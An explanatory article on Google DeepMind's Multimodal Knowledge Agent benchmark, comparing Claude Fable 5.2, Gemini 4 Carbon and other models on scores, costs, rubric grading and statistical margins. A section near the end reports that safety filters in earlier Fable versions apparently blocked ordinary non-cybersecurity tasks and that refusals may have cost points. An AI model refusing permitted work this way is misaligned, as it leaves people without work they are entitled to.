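# Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon on Google's benchmark of visual office work

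## What did Google test, and what was the result?

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, released the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark, or MKA, on 10 November 2026. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of marking the answers, which lets people compare AI models on the same work. MKA contains 200 office tasks from fields such as architecture, radiology, land surveying and accounting. The tasks depend on files that a person would have to look at, such as floor plans, circuit diagrams, medical scans and maps. "Multimodal" means that the tasks combine pictures and text.

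Google tested one of its own models, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 73.3%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came second with 71.9%. *MKA*, the technical paper on the benchmark (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), describes the two models as "within statistical noise" of each other and reports that Fable 5.2 cost about six times as much per task.

### The companies and their models

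Google DeepMind makes the Gemini models, Anthropic makes the Claude models, and OpenAI makes the GPT models, including those in ChatGPT. The three companies compete directly. Each sells subscriptions to individuals and access through an API (application programming interface), which lets another firm's software send work to the model. Firms pay for API access by volume, and the costs Google published for MKA are API costs.

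Artificial Analysis, which tests other companies' models and publishes rankings, launched MKA in partnership with Google and hosts the public leaderboard. Its main ranking, the Intelligence Index, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one number, which gives some idea of how strong the four models in the MKA paper are. When Artificial Analysis (2026) published the fifth version of the index on 27 October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points and GPT-6 Astra followed with 57. Gemini 4 Carbon then entered at the top, and by 10 November Fable 5.2 had displaced it, as Franzen reported in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (2026). The three models Google compared with Gemini were therefore strong, since Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 had both held first place within about two weeks and GPT-6 Astra had come within a point of it.

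OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), it went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and API developers to follow within days. Claude Opus 5.5 seems to be about the same age, because Anthropic's system card for it, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, dates from September 2026.

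The other two models were brand new. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in late October, but at first only selected cybersecurity defenders could use it, as Franzen notes. Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 the day before. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are two versions of the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic offers it to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The improvements Anthropic lists for the new version include vision, which matters for a test like MKA.

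### How a model works through a task

In MKA, each model works as an agent, using tools to carry out a whole task by itself over many steps. A model alone can only take in text and images and produce text. To open a file or run a calculation, it needs a harness, the software that supplies its tools and files, carries out its commands and sets its limits. Google used Stirrup, an open-source harness made by Artificial Analysis. All four models had the same tools, instructions and limits, so that differences in the results would come from the models.

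To start a task, Stirrup sends the model a written request and the locations of the input files. The files stay unopened until the model asks for them. For example, the model might reply with a command to turn one page of a PDF into an image, and then with another to view the image. Stirrup runs each command and sends back the result with the conversation so far. Each time the model receives the conversation and replies or calls a tool counts as one turn. The task ends when the model declares that it has finished, or when it reaches the limit of 250 turns or eight hours. The deliverable is the work the model hands in at the end. It is usually a report, a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an image, but in 24 of the 200 tasks it is just a written answer.

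AI companies count and bill usage in tokens, with separate prices for what goes into the model and what comes out. A token is a small piece of data, often a word or part of one, and images also count as tokens. Anthropic set the price of Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. An agent gets through a million tokens quickly because every turn sends the earlier conversation again. Singh and colleagues counted an average of 40.48 million tokens per task for Fable 5.2 and 7.05 million for Carbon.

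### The scores and the costs

An AI grader compares each deliverable with a list of yes-or-no checks that experts wrote for that task. Each check is a criterion, and a criterion might ask whether a certain figure in a spreadsheet falls within a stated range. The more important criteria carry more weight. The weighted share of criteria that a model meets, averaged over the 200 tasks, is its Overall WSR (weighted satisfaction rate). Singh and colleagues give these averages for the four models:

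| Model | Company | Overall WSR | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 73.26% | $35.28 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 71.89% | $5.63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 70.98% | $10.29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 69.34% | $6.03 |

Fable 5.2's score of 73.3% in the third column is the share of checks it passed, not the share of tasks it completed. The average task has 71.4 criteria. If all of them counted equally, that score would leave about 19 unmet in a task of average length. This calculation from the paper's averages is rough because the criteria have different weights. Some of the missed checks may be trivial, but others may be important. A building report with the wrong total on its last page could still score well, since the grader gives credit for every other check the report passes.

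Singh and colleagues chose not to publish how many of the 200 tasks any model got entirely right. They argue that this number would be brittle, because with more than 70 checks in a task, one small omission or grader mistake would turn a pass into a failure. That is a fair reason not to use it as a headline score. But an employer deciding whether to send an AI-made report to a client without checking it would want this number, and it can't be worked out from the published scores.

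The fourth column shows the average amount a customer would have paid per task through the API at list prices, after the discount that providers give on input they have already processed. The four scores are within four percentage points of one another, but the highest cost is more than six times the lowest. Carbon was the cheapest, and GPT-6 Astra, which scored lowest, cost 40 cents more per task. All 200 tasks together would have cost about $7,060 with Fable 5.2 and about $1,130 with Carbon. Fable 5.2 cost more mostly because it did more work on each task, and partly because its tokens have a higher price.

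### How Google announced it

Google published the result on the same day in a post on its blog and in a technical paper, with different emphasis in each. In the post, *Introducing the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark*, Doshi and Caine (2026), a product manager and an engineer at Google DeepMind, presented MKA to a general audience and linked to the paper.

In *Claude Fable 5.2 edges Gemini 4 Carbon on Google's benchmark*, published on the news site PPC Land, Rijo (2026) quotes Doshi and Caine as writing that Carbon "achieves #2 in quality among the models we tested" and that it works at "6x lower cost on average compared to the top scoring model". Rijo points out that they did not name the top-scoring model. Singh and colleagues name it in their paper's abstract as Fable 5.2.

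Both statements Rijo quotes are accurate. Carbon had the second-highest average, and $5.63 is a little under a sixth of $35.28. Leaving out the name of a competitor's winning model is ordinary marketing, and the link to the full results makes this a mild case. However, Singh and colleagues found the top three models statistically indistinguishable on the harder criteria, so the "#2" ranking is as uncertain as first place. In their conclusion, they put the same numbers more flatteringly, describing Carbon as "matching top deliverable quality".

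Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), also published on 10 November, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first. Its leaderboard uses Climb-WSR, which counts only the harder criteria, so the scores are lower. Fable 5.2 scores 57%, Carbon 54% and Opus 5.5 53%, which match the paper's figures to the nearest point. The costs differ slightly from Google's. Artificial Analysis gives $31.97 per task for Fable 5.2 and $6.29 for Carbon, a ratio of about five, while Google's ratio is six.

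The leaderboard also covers models that Google left out of its paper, some of which are far cheaper. GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, cost $1.11 per task and scored within ten points of Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 led in five of the ten industries (tied with Claude Sonnet 5.5 in finance), Opus 5.5 led in education and construction, and Carbon led in healthcare. Each industry has only 20 tasks, so a narrow lead is weak evidence that a model is better in that industry.

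### One day apart

Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 late in the morning of 9 November, California time, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The post by Doshi and Caine is timestamped 16:00 UTC on 10 November, about 20 to 21 hours later, as is Google's announcement that Carbon was generally available. Google thus released the benchmark and the model together, which gave it benchmark results to report about the model.

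Singh and colleagues give no dates for their runs, so it is not clear when Google tested Fable 5.2. The model took an average of 83.2 minutes per task, or about 277 hours for the full set. To fit that between the two launches, the researchers would have had to run many tasks in parallel, which is possible. They may also have had access to the model before its launch.

Google included Fable 5.2, a day-old competitor that pushed Carbon into second place, which counts in the company's favour. Without Fable 5.2, Carbon would have had the highest average of the remaining three models, and Doshi and Caine could have claimed first place.

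Newer models soon followed the four that Google tested. On 26 November, the research firm SemiAnalysis published results from its own benchmark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which included two models missing from Google's paper: OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon.

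## What do the 200 tasks ask an AI agent to do?

Google's MKA has 20 tasks in each of ten sectors: healthcare, science, education, engineering, construction, finance, general business, law and government, software and data, and logistics and mapping. Within these sectors, Singh and colleagues count 83 occupations, ranging from familiar office jobs such as accountant, attorney and management consultant to specialised ones such as marine underwriter, wildlife biologist and telestroke neurologist (a doctor who assesses stroke patients remotely). With an average of about 2.4 tasks per occupation, the scores give a rough picture of visual office work in general but almost no information about how well a model would do any one of these jobs.

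### What goes in and what comes out

For each task, the agent gets a written request that explains the situation, the requirements and what to produce. It also gets between 2 and 45 input files, with an average of 7.3 per task and a total of 1,459. In 176 of the 200 tasks, the agent has to create or modify a file. The table shows the main input and output formats.

| Format | Share of input files | Share of tasks with this as the main deliverable |
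|---|---|---|
| PDF | 43.0% | 22.5% |
| Image or scan | 22.9% | 4.5% |
| Spreadsheet | 10.9% | 16.0% |
| Word document | 10.2% | 21.0% |
| Text (for inputs, also map data) | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| Slide deck | 3.5% | 17.0% |
| Plain-text table (CSV or TSV) | 3.4% | none |
| Interactive web page | counted as text | 4.0% |

PDFs and images make up about two thirds of MKA's inputs, but some of the PDFs are mostly text. The agent has to look at a floor plan, for example, while a program can usually extract the words of a commercial lease. Only nine tasks call for an image as output. Most require the agent to find information in drawings, charts and documents and turn it into a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides.

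Artificial Analysis found that Word documents and text files were the hardest file types to produce. No model scored above 52% on the harder criteria for either. Fable 5.2 led or shared the lead on PDFs, Word documents, spreadsheets and presentations, and two Gemini models led on images. Oddly, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came first on text files, ahead of all the models in Google's paper. Luck may explain some of these results, since there are only 30 text tasks and nine image tasks.

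### Who wrote the tasks, and how long they take

Professionals from each field, all with at least five years of professional experience, wrote the tasks. For each task, the writer put together the input files, solved the task to produce a reference answer, and wrote the grading criteria with a justification for each. Another expert in the same kind of job then checked that the task was accurate and realistic.

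Google has given two accounts of what takes three to eight hours. According to Rijo, the blog post by Doshi and Caine presents each task as a project that takes a seasoned professional that long. The paper by Singh and colleagues applies the figure to everything the task's author did, including assembling the files and writing the criteria. Doshi and Caine also co-wrote the paper, so the post may be a loose summary of it.

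"Three to eight hours" is not a sound figure to compare with Carbon's average of 29 minutes when estimating how much time an agent saves. Writing the criteria must have taken up a good part of those hours. At only two minutes for each criterion and its justification, the average list of 71.4 would take about 2.4 hours, which leaves little of a three-hour total for the task itself. On the other hand, the experts had chosen the files themselves and knew what was in them, so a colleague seeing the files for the first time might need longer to solve the task than they did. Singh and colleagues report no times for such colleagues.

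### Private and public tasks

Google has not published the 200 tasks. If they were on the web, they could end up in the training data of future models, and a model might then score well because it had already seen the answers, a problem AI researchers call contamination. Some of the material still leaves Google, because running the benchmark sends each request, and any files the model opens, to the company that hosts the model.

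Google also released ten other tasks, one per sector, under the name MKA-Showcase. They don't count towards the published scores, but anyone can download their requests, input files and criteria to see what kind of work the benchmark involves and how strict the criteria are. They are less useful for checking the quality of the whole set, because ten is a small sample and Google chose which ones to release.

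### Solar panels in Nottingham

One of the public tasks is for a GIS analyst, someone who works with digital maps and the data attached to them (GIS stands for geographic information system). The job is to assess rooftops in a city for solar panels and pick out the five best buildings owned by the council. The agent gets nine files, which contain:

- a reference map of the study area, as an ordinary image with no labels
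- map layers with administrative boundaries, building outlines and heritage information
- grids of numbers covering the area, which give the elevation at one-metre intervals, measured by laser, and the amount of sunlight
- a spreadsheet listing the council's property
- a text file with the rules for screening buildings.

The request doesn't name the study area, so the agent first has to identify it from the unlabelled map, which shows the City of Nottingham in England. If it gets this wrong, it may analyse the wrong buildings.

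Then it has to combine the other files, which is hard because they describe the same buildings in different ways. The spreadsheet lists properties in rows, the building layer contains shapes, and the elevation and sunlight data are grids that don't mark individual buildings. A sensible approach would be to keep only the buildings inside the city boundary and match them with the council's list. The agent could then lay each outline over the grids to estimate how much sun the roof gets, check the building against the heritage layer, and apply the screening rules. A mistake at any step could put the wrong building in the top five, and the report might still look convincing.

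The agent must produce a Word report with maps among the text and a ranked table of the five buildings. A grader checks it against 62 criteria.

The agent may be able to avoid looking at the map. The boundary and building layers are in GeoJSON, a format that stores coordinates as text. If those layers cover only Nottingham, a program could read the coordinates and identify the city. If they cover several places, the agent would still need the map to tell which one the request is about.

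Another public task, for a workforce planning analyst, seems to leave less room for this kind of shortcut. Two of its six input files are images of alluvial charts, in which the width of each band shows how many people move from one group to another. The agent has to trace the bands between 15 departments in both charts and rank the departments that feed each one most and least often. It delivers the result as a two-sheet Excel workbook in the company's branding. The task has 90 criteria. A third task calls for six slides for an engineering lab, and the agent has to read measurements from a drawing of a mechanism and use them to solve equations about how it moves.

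### What happens during a run

Stirrup gives the agent four tools:

- code_exec runs commands and Python programs on a Linux system set up for that task alone, with software already installed for reading and creating office documents.
- view_image shows the model a picture.
- web_search looks things up on the internet.
- finish hands in the work and ends the run, after checking that the files the agent lists actually exist.

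In the Nottingham task, an agent would probably use `view_image` for the map and `code_exec` for nearly everything else, since the elevation and sunlight data are far easier to handle as numbers. `view_image` accepts only ordinary image formats, so the agent has to convert PDF pages and slides with `code_exec` first. It can also convert the pages of its own report and look for cut-off tables or overlapping labels. Nobody tells it to fix such problems, and `finish` checks only that the files are there.

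Singh and colleagues describe how Gemini 4 Carbon handled a construction task about road repairs. The input included an inspection report with photographs, a manual for classifying damage, and contractors' rates. The report's written log left out some damage visible in the photographs. The agent had to find this damage and include it in a cost estimate. Carbon extracted the photographs, zoomed in on parts of them and compared what it saw with the manual. It used view_image 68 times, and its runs on this task averaged 43 turns. In every run, it found the potholes that were missing from the log.

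Google set up the image tool for MKA to keep images at their original resolution, which matters for work like this. The image tool for GDPval-AA, a different office benchmark, shrinks pictures to at most one megapixel, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' description of its testing methods. An architectural sheet measuring 36 by 24 inches has about 19 megapixels at 150 dots per inch, so shrinking it to one megapixel would probably make the smaller dimensions unreadable. An agent could crop the drawing first, but that would take more turns.

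The agent can also access the internet, through web_search and the programs it runs. This is realistic, because most people can look things up at work. However, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, an agent might find information online that it was supposed to get from the pictures. Several of Artificial Analysis' other office benchmarks allow no internet access. For its own MKA runs, Artificial Analysis lists an additional tool for fetching web pages, which Google's paper doesn't mention. An agent can already download pages with code_exec, so the extra tool probably makes little difference.

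### Limits and failed runs

Each command is limited to five minutes, in addition to the overall limit of 250 turns or eight hours. If the model replies without using a tool, Stirrup prompts it to continue. During the last 20 turns, Stirrup shows the model how many are left so that it can hand something in before they run out.

Long runs are also limited by the model's context window, the amount of text and images it can take in at once. Stirrup allows up to a million tokens where the model supports it. When the conversation reaches 70% of the model's limit, Stirrup replaces it with a summary so that the work can go on. AI developers call this compaction. A summary of a drawing is bound to leave out details, so an agent that later needs one more measurement may have to open the drawing again.

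Google repeated runs that failed because of temporary technical faults, such as an API error, but not runs that reached the turn or time limit. For those, the grader marked whatever the agent had produced by then. This is more lenient than the rule in Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal work, where Artificial Analysis gives zero to any run that hits the turn limit. In MKA, an agent therefore benefits from saving a rough version early and improving it.

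Singh and colleagues don't report how many runs hit a limit. Fable 5.2 was probably the most at risk of this, since it averaged 129 turns per task and Carbon averaged 47. Fable's average is about half the maximum number of turns, but some of its runs must have been much longer.

A run that produces nothing, such as one where the model refuses the task on safety grounds, scores zero on every criterion. If Fable refused a task on which it would otherwise have scored its average of 73.3%, its overall score would fall by about 0.37 percentage points. Four such refusals would lower it by about 1.5 points, slightly more than its lead over Carbon. Singh and colleagues don't report the number of refusals, so we can't tell whether any model lost points this way.

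### Did another model do some of Fable's work?

Refusals are a particular concern with Fable because Anthropic built safeguards into it for cybersecurity and biology. The safeguards may also cause a weaker model to answer some requests. In September, the software blogger paddo (2026) described in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* how this worked in two earlier versions, Fable 5 and 5.1. When an automatic filter flagged a request, a weaker Claude model answered it, which is known as a fallback. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 were the same underlying model, yet Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. paddo attributes the gap to tasks unrelated to cybersecurity triggering the cybersecurity safeguards.

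Artificial Analysis labels the model "Max, Default Fallback" in its *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. "Max" is the effort setting, which controls how much reasoning the model does. "Default Fallback" most likely means that Artificial Analysis left on Anthropic's standard arrangement, in which another model takes over whenever the safeguards block Fable.

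It is unclear whether this happened in MKA. The MKA leaderboard lists the model only as "Claude Fable 5.2 (max)". Artificial Analysis uses the same short name elsewhere for the version with the fallback, which suggests that the leaderboard result includes it. Google ran its own tests for the paper, and Singh and colleagues don't mention a fallback. If Google had it switched on, another Claude model may have contributed to the 73.3%. If it was off, any blocked request could have ended in a refusal and a score of zero.

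In both cases the safeguards would be more likely to lower Fable's score than to raise it. The effect was probably small, because few office tasks resemble hacking or work with dangerous pathogens. It would most likely appear in healthcare and science, where the tasks include work for molecular biologists and medicinal chemists. Gemini models led both sectors on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, but this is weak evidence of an effect, because Fable came first in software and data, where the cybersecurity filter would be most likely to interfere.

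## How is a finished file turned into a score?

An AI grader, which Singh and colleagues call the autorater, scores each file against the task's rubric, a list of criteria.

The 200 rubrics contain 14,284 criteria, each with an expert-chosen weight from 1 to 5. According to Singh and colleagues, the criteria are objective checks of things like calculated values, required fields and formatting rules. If a criterion gives a range or an approximate value, any answer within the tolerance passes.

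Splitting a report into 70 small questions makes the grading more consistent, because two people will agree more easily on whether a total lies between two numbers than on whether a report is good. But clear writing or sound judgement only counts if the expert found a way to turn it into a check. All the weights are positive, so a mistake such as an invented figure lowers the score only if one of the criteria covers it.

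### Does accuracy count for 75%?

According to Rijo, Doshi and Caine wrote in their blog post that factual accuracy makes up 75% of the checks' weight and visual design 25%. This split doesn't appear in the technical paper, where the scoring formula uses only the weights from 1 to 5 and has no separate shares for accuracy and design.

The statement could still be true. Google may have told the experts to aim for that split, or someone may have added up the weights afterwards and found that accuracy made up about three quarters. Spider's Web's *Google sprawdza, czy AI naprawdę rozumie dokumenty. Zbudował test 200 zadań* (2026), a Polish news report on the launch, also describes the criteria as covering both the correctness of the information and the quality of the material. Outsiders can't check the percentages because the 200 rubrics are private. They could sort the criteria of the ten public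 tasks by hand, but the result would be weak evidence about the other 200.

The split affects how to interpret the scores. Suppose the split held in every task. If Claude Fable 5.2 met every design check, its 73.3% would mean that it got about 64% of the factual content right, by weight. If it met only half of the design checks, that figure would be 81%. Google doesn't publish separate scores for accuracy and design that would show which figure is closer.

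### From yes-or-no marks to a percentage

For a single task, the weighted satisfaction rate (WSR) is:

WSR = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

One of Google's sample tasks, which Spider's Web describes, can serve as an example. The agent gets the plans of a five-storey building along with sections and elevations, which are drawings of the building cut through and seen from outside. It has to check whether the doors, windows and other elements match across the drawings, and then present the errors in slides with excerpts from the drawings as evidence. The real rubric is much longer, but imagine one with just these five invented criteria:

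| Invented criterion | Weight | Type | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every window that differs between the drawings | 5 | Climb | No |
| Explains which drawing to correct for each error found | 4 | Climb | Yes |
| Delivers the result as a slide deck | 3 | Regression | Yes |
| Gives every slide a title | 2 | Regression | Yes |
| Keeps all measurements in the excerpts readable | 1 | Climb | No |

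The agent met criteria with weights of 4, 3 and 2, out of a total of 15, so its Overall WSR is 9/15, or 60%. The weights make no difference here, because the agent met three of the five criteria, which is also 60%. If it had found every window but failed to explain the corrections, it would have scored 10/15, or 67%.

The "Type" column labels each criterion as climb (harder) or regression (easier), and the same formula gives a score for each type. The climb criteria have a total weight of 10 and the agent met only the one weighted 4, so its Climb-WSR is 40%. It met both regression criteria, so its Regression-WSR is 100%.

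Each of the 200 tasks counts equally in the average, however long its rubric is. A single criterion therefore matters more in a task with 40 criteria than in one with 100.

### How four earlier models sorted the criteria

Google used four other AI models to decide which criteria were hard: its own Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.8 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model did the tasks three times, and the autorater graded the results. If each model met a criterion in at least two of its three runs, it became a regression criterion. Otherwise, it became a climb criterion.

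This produced 6,396 regression criteria and 7,888 climb criteria. Every task has climb criteria, but 20 have no regression criteria, partly because Google labelled every criterion as climb in tasks where the four models kept running out of context.

Each group is named for its purpose. In software development, a regression is something that used to work and no longer does, so the regression criteria show whether a new model has lost an ability that older ones had. The climb criteria show how much progress is left to make. Climb-WSR is the headline score in both the paper and the leaderboard.

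The earlier models may be able to meet a climb criterion, since a criterion joins that group if just one of the four fails it in at least two of three runs. Suppose each model had an 80% chance of meeting a criterion in any run. If the runs are independent, the chance that all four would meet it at least twice in three runs is only about 64%. So about a third of such criteria would end up in the climb group, even though every model usually meets them.

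The leaderboard results also show that the earlier models could already do part of the climb group. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the four, scored within ten points of Fable 5.2's 57% on Climb-WSR, so it met close to half of these criteria by weight. Claude Sonnet 5.5, another of the four, narrowly came first in law and government.

None of the four models in Google's paper took part in the sorting, and the same split applies to all of them. Different sorting models would have produced a different split, which might have suited one company's newer models better. Overall WSR doesn't depend on the split because it uses every criterion.

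### Why Fable has three different scores

Singh and colleagues report these averages:

| Model | Climb-WSR | Regression-WSR | Overall WSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 56.56% | 95.71% | 73.26% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.34% | 96.36% | 71.89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.01% | 95.81% | 70.98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.24% | 95.17% | 69.34% |

Fable 5.2 scores 56.6% on climb criteria, 95.7% on regression criteria and 73.3% on the full rubrics. About 55% of all criteria are climb and 45% are regression. Averaging the first two scores in those proportions gives about 74%, close to the published 73.3%. The match isn't exact because criteria have different weights, each task counts equally, and 20 tasks have no regression criteria.

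Assuming all criteria count equally, Fable missed about 17 of the 39 climb criteria and one or two regression criteria in an average task. The high Regression-WSR is unsurprising, since Google put criteria in that group because four weaker models could already meet them. The score still shows that the newer models have kept nearly all of those abilities.

Fable did better than Carbon on the climb criteria, while Carbon did slightly better on the easier regression criteria. Including the regression criteria narrows Fable's lead from 2.2 points on Climb-WSR to 1.4 points on Overall WSR. Climb-WSR is better for telling strong models apart, but Overall WSR gives a better idea of the quality of the file a customer receives, because it also covers the easy parts.

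### What the autorater does

The autorater is itself an agent, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. It receives the files the agent handed in, the agent's final message, the original request, and the rubric with its weights. It can run programs and look at images, much like the agents it grades. Singh and colleagues published its full instructions, which set out roughly this procedure:

1. Convert Word documents, slides and spreadsheets to PDF, turn the pages into images, and look at them one at a time. Programs that extract text often miss things a person would see, such as colours or words inside a table.
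2. Export each sheet of a spreadsheet as plain text as well, because a wide table can run off the edge of a PDF page.
3. If a total looks blank, read the formula in the cell or calculate the result before deciding that the number is missing. Some spreadsheets made by programs contain formulas without saved results.
4. Use programs for details that are hard to see, such as heading styles or the exact text of a formula.
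5. Search the whole file before deciding that something is absent.
6. Submit one verdict for every criterion, with the reasoning written before the decision and a list of the files used.

A Word document that is one page over the limit still passes, because the free office program that the autorater uses may break pages differently from Microsoft Word. If an agent answers in its final message without creating a file, it can still get credit for the content, but it fails any criterion that requires a file.

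The autorater doesn't receive the input files. In the road repair task, for example, it can check whether the cost estimate includes the potholes listed in the rubric, but it can't look for them in the photographs. Grading is much easier than doing the task because the rubric supplies the answers, so Luna can still grade stronger models, even though it scored below Carbon on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard for the benchmark.

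It also means the autorater is unlikely to catch a mistake in the rubric. If the expert misread a drawing and the agent read it correctly, the agent would probably lose the point. The second expert's review should make such mistakes less common, but Singh and colleagues don't estimate how many remain.

### How often the autorater agrees with experts

To test the autorater, Google had human experts grade deliverables from 50 tasks. Three experts graded each deliverable without seeing the autorater's verdicts, and the autorater graded it three times. Singh and colleagues then compared the verdicts on each criterion, giving more weight to the more important criteria.

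The autorater agreed with the experts 96.2% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 99.8% of the time. Such close agreement among people makes sense for narrow factual checks, though it would be surprising for judgments of general quality. Unclear criteria can't explain most of the autorater's disagreements, because it differed from an expert in 3.8% of comparisons, while two experts differed in only 0.2%.

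Some agreement would happen by luck. The experts and the autorater each passed about 70% of the criteria, by weight. Two graders who handed out passes at random at that rate would both pass a criterion 49% of the time and both fail it 9% of the time, so they would agree on about 58%. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

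The paper's figures give a kappa of (0.962 − 0.576) ÷ (1 − 0.576), or 0.91. A kappa of 0 means the graders agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. By this measure, the autorater is very good, though clearly less consistent than the experts.

Singh and colleagues also treated the majority verdict of the three experts as correct and counted the autorater's errors:

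| Error | What happened | Share of all criteria | How often it happened when possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| False pass | The experts failed the criterion and the autorater passed it | 2.4% | 7.1% of criteria the experts failed |
| False fail | The experts passed the criterion and the autorater failed it | 1.4% | 2.1% of criteria the experts passed |

Together, the errors affect 3.8% of criteria, which would mean two or three wrong verdicts in an average task.

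False passes often happened when the autorater was too lenient with a borderline answer. For example, it might give credit because the right number appeared somewhere in a report, even though the agent had chosen a different one. It also accepted content that lacked a required label. False fails often happened when the autorater required exact wording but the experts accepted an equivalent. Others happened when it read the code of an interactive page without running it. Only 4% of tasks have an interactive web page as the main deliverable, so that problem should have little effect on overall scores.

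The autorater's instructions may partly explain its generosity. They contain repeated warnings not to overlook content that is there, but much less about accepting content that is wrong. For someone who relies on the finished work, a false pass is usually worse than a false fail because it hides a mistake.

The two kinds of error largely cancel out in the overall average. If the autorater made them at the same rates for every model across the whole benchmark, Fable's true score would be about 72.9%, not 73.3%, and Carbon's would be about 71.4%, not 71.9%. Fable's score on Climb-WSR would fall further, from 56.6% to about 54.5%, because there are more failures for the autorater to miss. These are rough estimates from the published error rates, and they would not hold if the autorater were more lenient with some companies' models than with others.

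Grading each deliverable several times probably wouldn't help much. In the study, majority verdicts raised kappa only from 0.911 to 0.919, which suggests that the autorater tends to repeat its mistakes. Repeated mistakes can also put a criterion that earlier models met into the climb group, if the autorater keeps failing their correct answers. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this happened to a small fraction of criteria.

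The study covered only a quarter of the tasks and focused on criteria with weights of 3 to 5. The researchers note that the agreement rate may be different for minor formatting checks. They also removed some redundant checks that high-scoring deliverables had passed, to better balance passes and failures in the sample. Those checks were probably easy to grade, so removing them may have made the autorater look slightly worse than it is. Omitting the low-weight criteria could have raised or lowered the agreement rate.

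### What a single average leaves out

Some criteria depend on others. In the Nottingham solar task, an agent that analyses the wrong city can't pick the right five buildings. The experts recorded such dependencies, called prerequisites, and labelled criteria as primary or secondary. Google used this information to write and check the rubrics but not to calculate the scores. An agent that analysed the wrong city could therefore still earn credit for producing a Word report with maps and a neatly ranked table.

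The alternative is gating, where a criterion counts only if the agent has also met its prerequisites. In the building example, the agent's score would fall from 60% to 33% if its explanation of the corrections counted only when it had found every mismatched window. That might be fairer to a client who needs a complete list of errors, but the agent would lose credit for correctly explaining the errors it did find. It could also lose that credit because of a single mistake by the autorater. Singh and colleagues kept the prerequisites in the data they released so that others can try gated scoring, though presumably only on the ten public tasks.

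The autorater's errors also support Google's decision not to report how many tasks each model got entirely right. If the autorater had a 2.1% chance of wrongly failing each criterion, independently of the others, a perfect deliverable with 71 criteria would get full marks only about 22% of the time. A count of entirely correct tasks would then be far too low.

Google could have reported a more robust measure, such as the share of tasks in which a model met at least 90% of the criteria by weight, or the share in which it met every criterion with a weight of 5. Human experts could also have checked the best deliverables for complete correctness.

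The margin of error for Fable's average implies that its scores on individual tasks had a standard deviation of roughly 18 points, meaning that they typically fell about that far from the average. Scores near 55% and 90% must therefore have been fairly common. However, two files with the same score can differ greatly in usefulness, since one may have several small formatting faults while the other has a wrong conclusion.

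Singh and colleagues also don't report how professionals who didn't write the tasks would score on the same rubrics, so there is no human score to compare with the models' results. A skilled architect or accountant would probably lose some points too, for instance by leaving out a required label or choosing a different format. Fable's 73.3% would be close to professional work if such people averaged 75%, but far below it if they averaged 95%.

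## Is Claude Fable 5.2's lead larger than chance?

Google's results favor Claude Fable 5.2, but its lead could be due to chance. On Climb-WSR, the score for the harder criteria, Fable averaged 2.22 percentage points more than Gemini 4 Carbon. Singh and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of −0.94 to +5.49 points for that gap. Since the interval includes zero, the two models may be equally good at this kind of work, or Carbon may be slightly better.

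### How the choice of tasks affects the scores

With another 200 tasks of the same kind, all the averages would have come out a little differently, because some tasks happen to suit one model better than another. Statisticians call this sampling error. They measure it with the standard error, which is roughly how far an average tends to land from the value that an unlimited supply of similar tasks would give:

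standard error = standard deviation of the task scores ÷ √(number of tasks)

The published margin for Fable implies that its Climb-WSR had a standard deviation of about 26 points between tasks. Its standard error is therefore 26 ÷ √200, or about 1.85 points. A 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to each side, which is 3.63 points here. If Google repeated the whole exercise many times with new tasks, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average. This table adds the margins to the averages, in percent:

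| Model | Climb-WSR | Overall WSR | Regression-WSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 56.56 ± 3.63 | 73.26 ± 2.45 | 95.71 ± 1.68 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.34 ± 3.24 | 71.89 ± 2.15 | 96.36 ± 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.01 ± 3.54 | 70.98 ± 2.46 | 95.81 ± 1.32 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.24 ± 3.25 | 69.34 ± 2.10 | 95.17 ± 1.07 |

Fable's margin of error on the easier regression criteria is nearly twice as wide as Carbon's. Zero scores on two tasks, perhaps from refusals, would be enough to explain the difference. A larger number of moderately low scores would also explain it, so the wider margin alone doesn't show that Fable refused any tasks.

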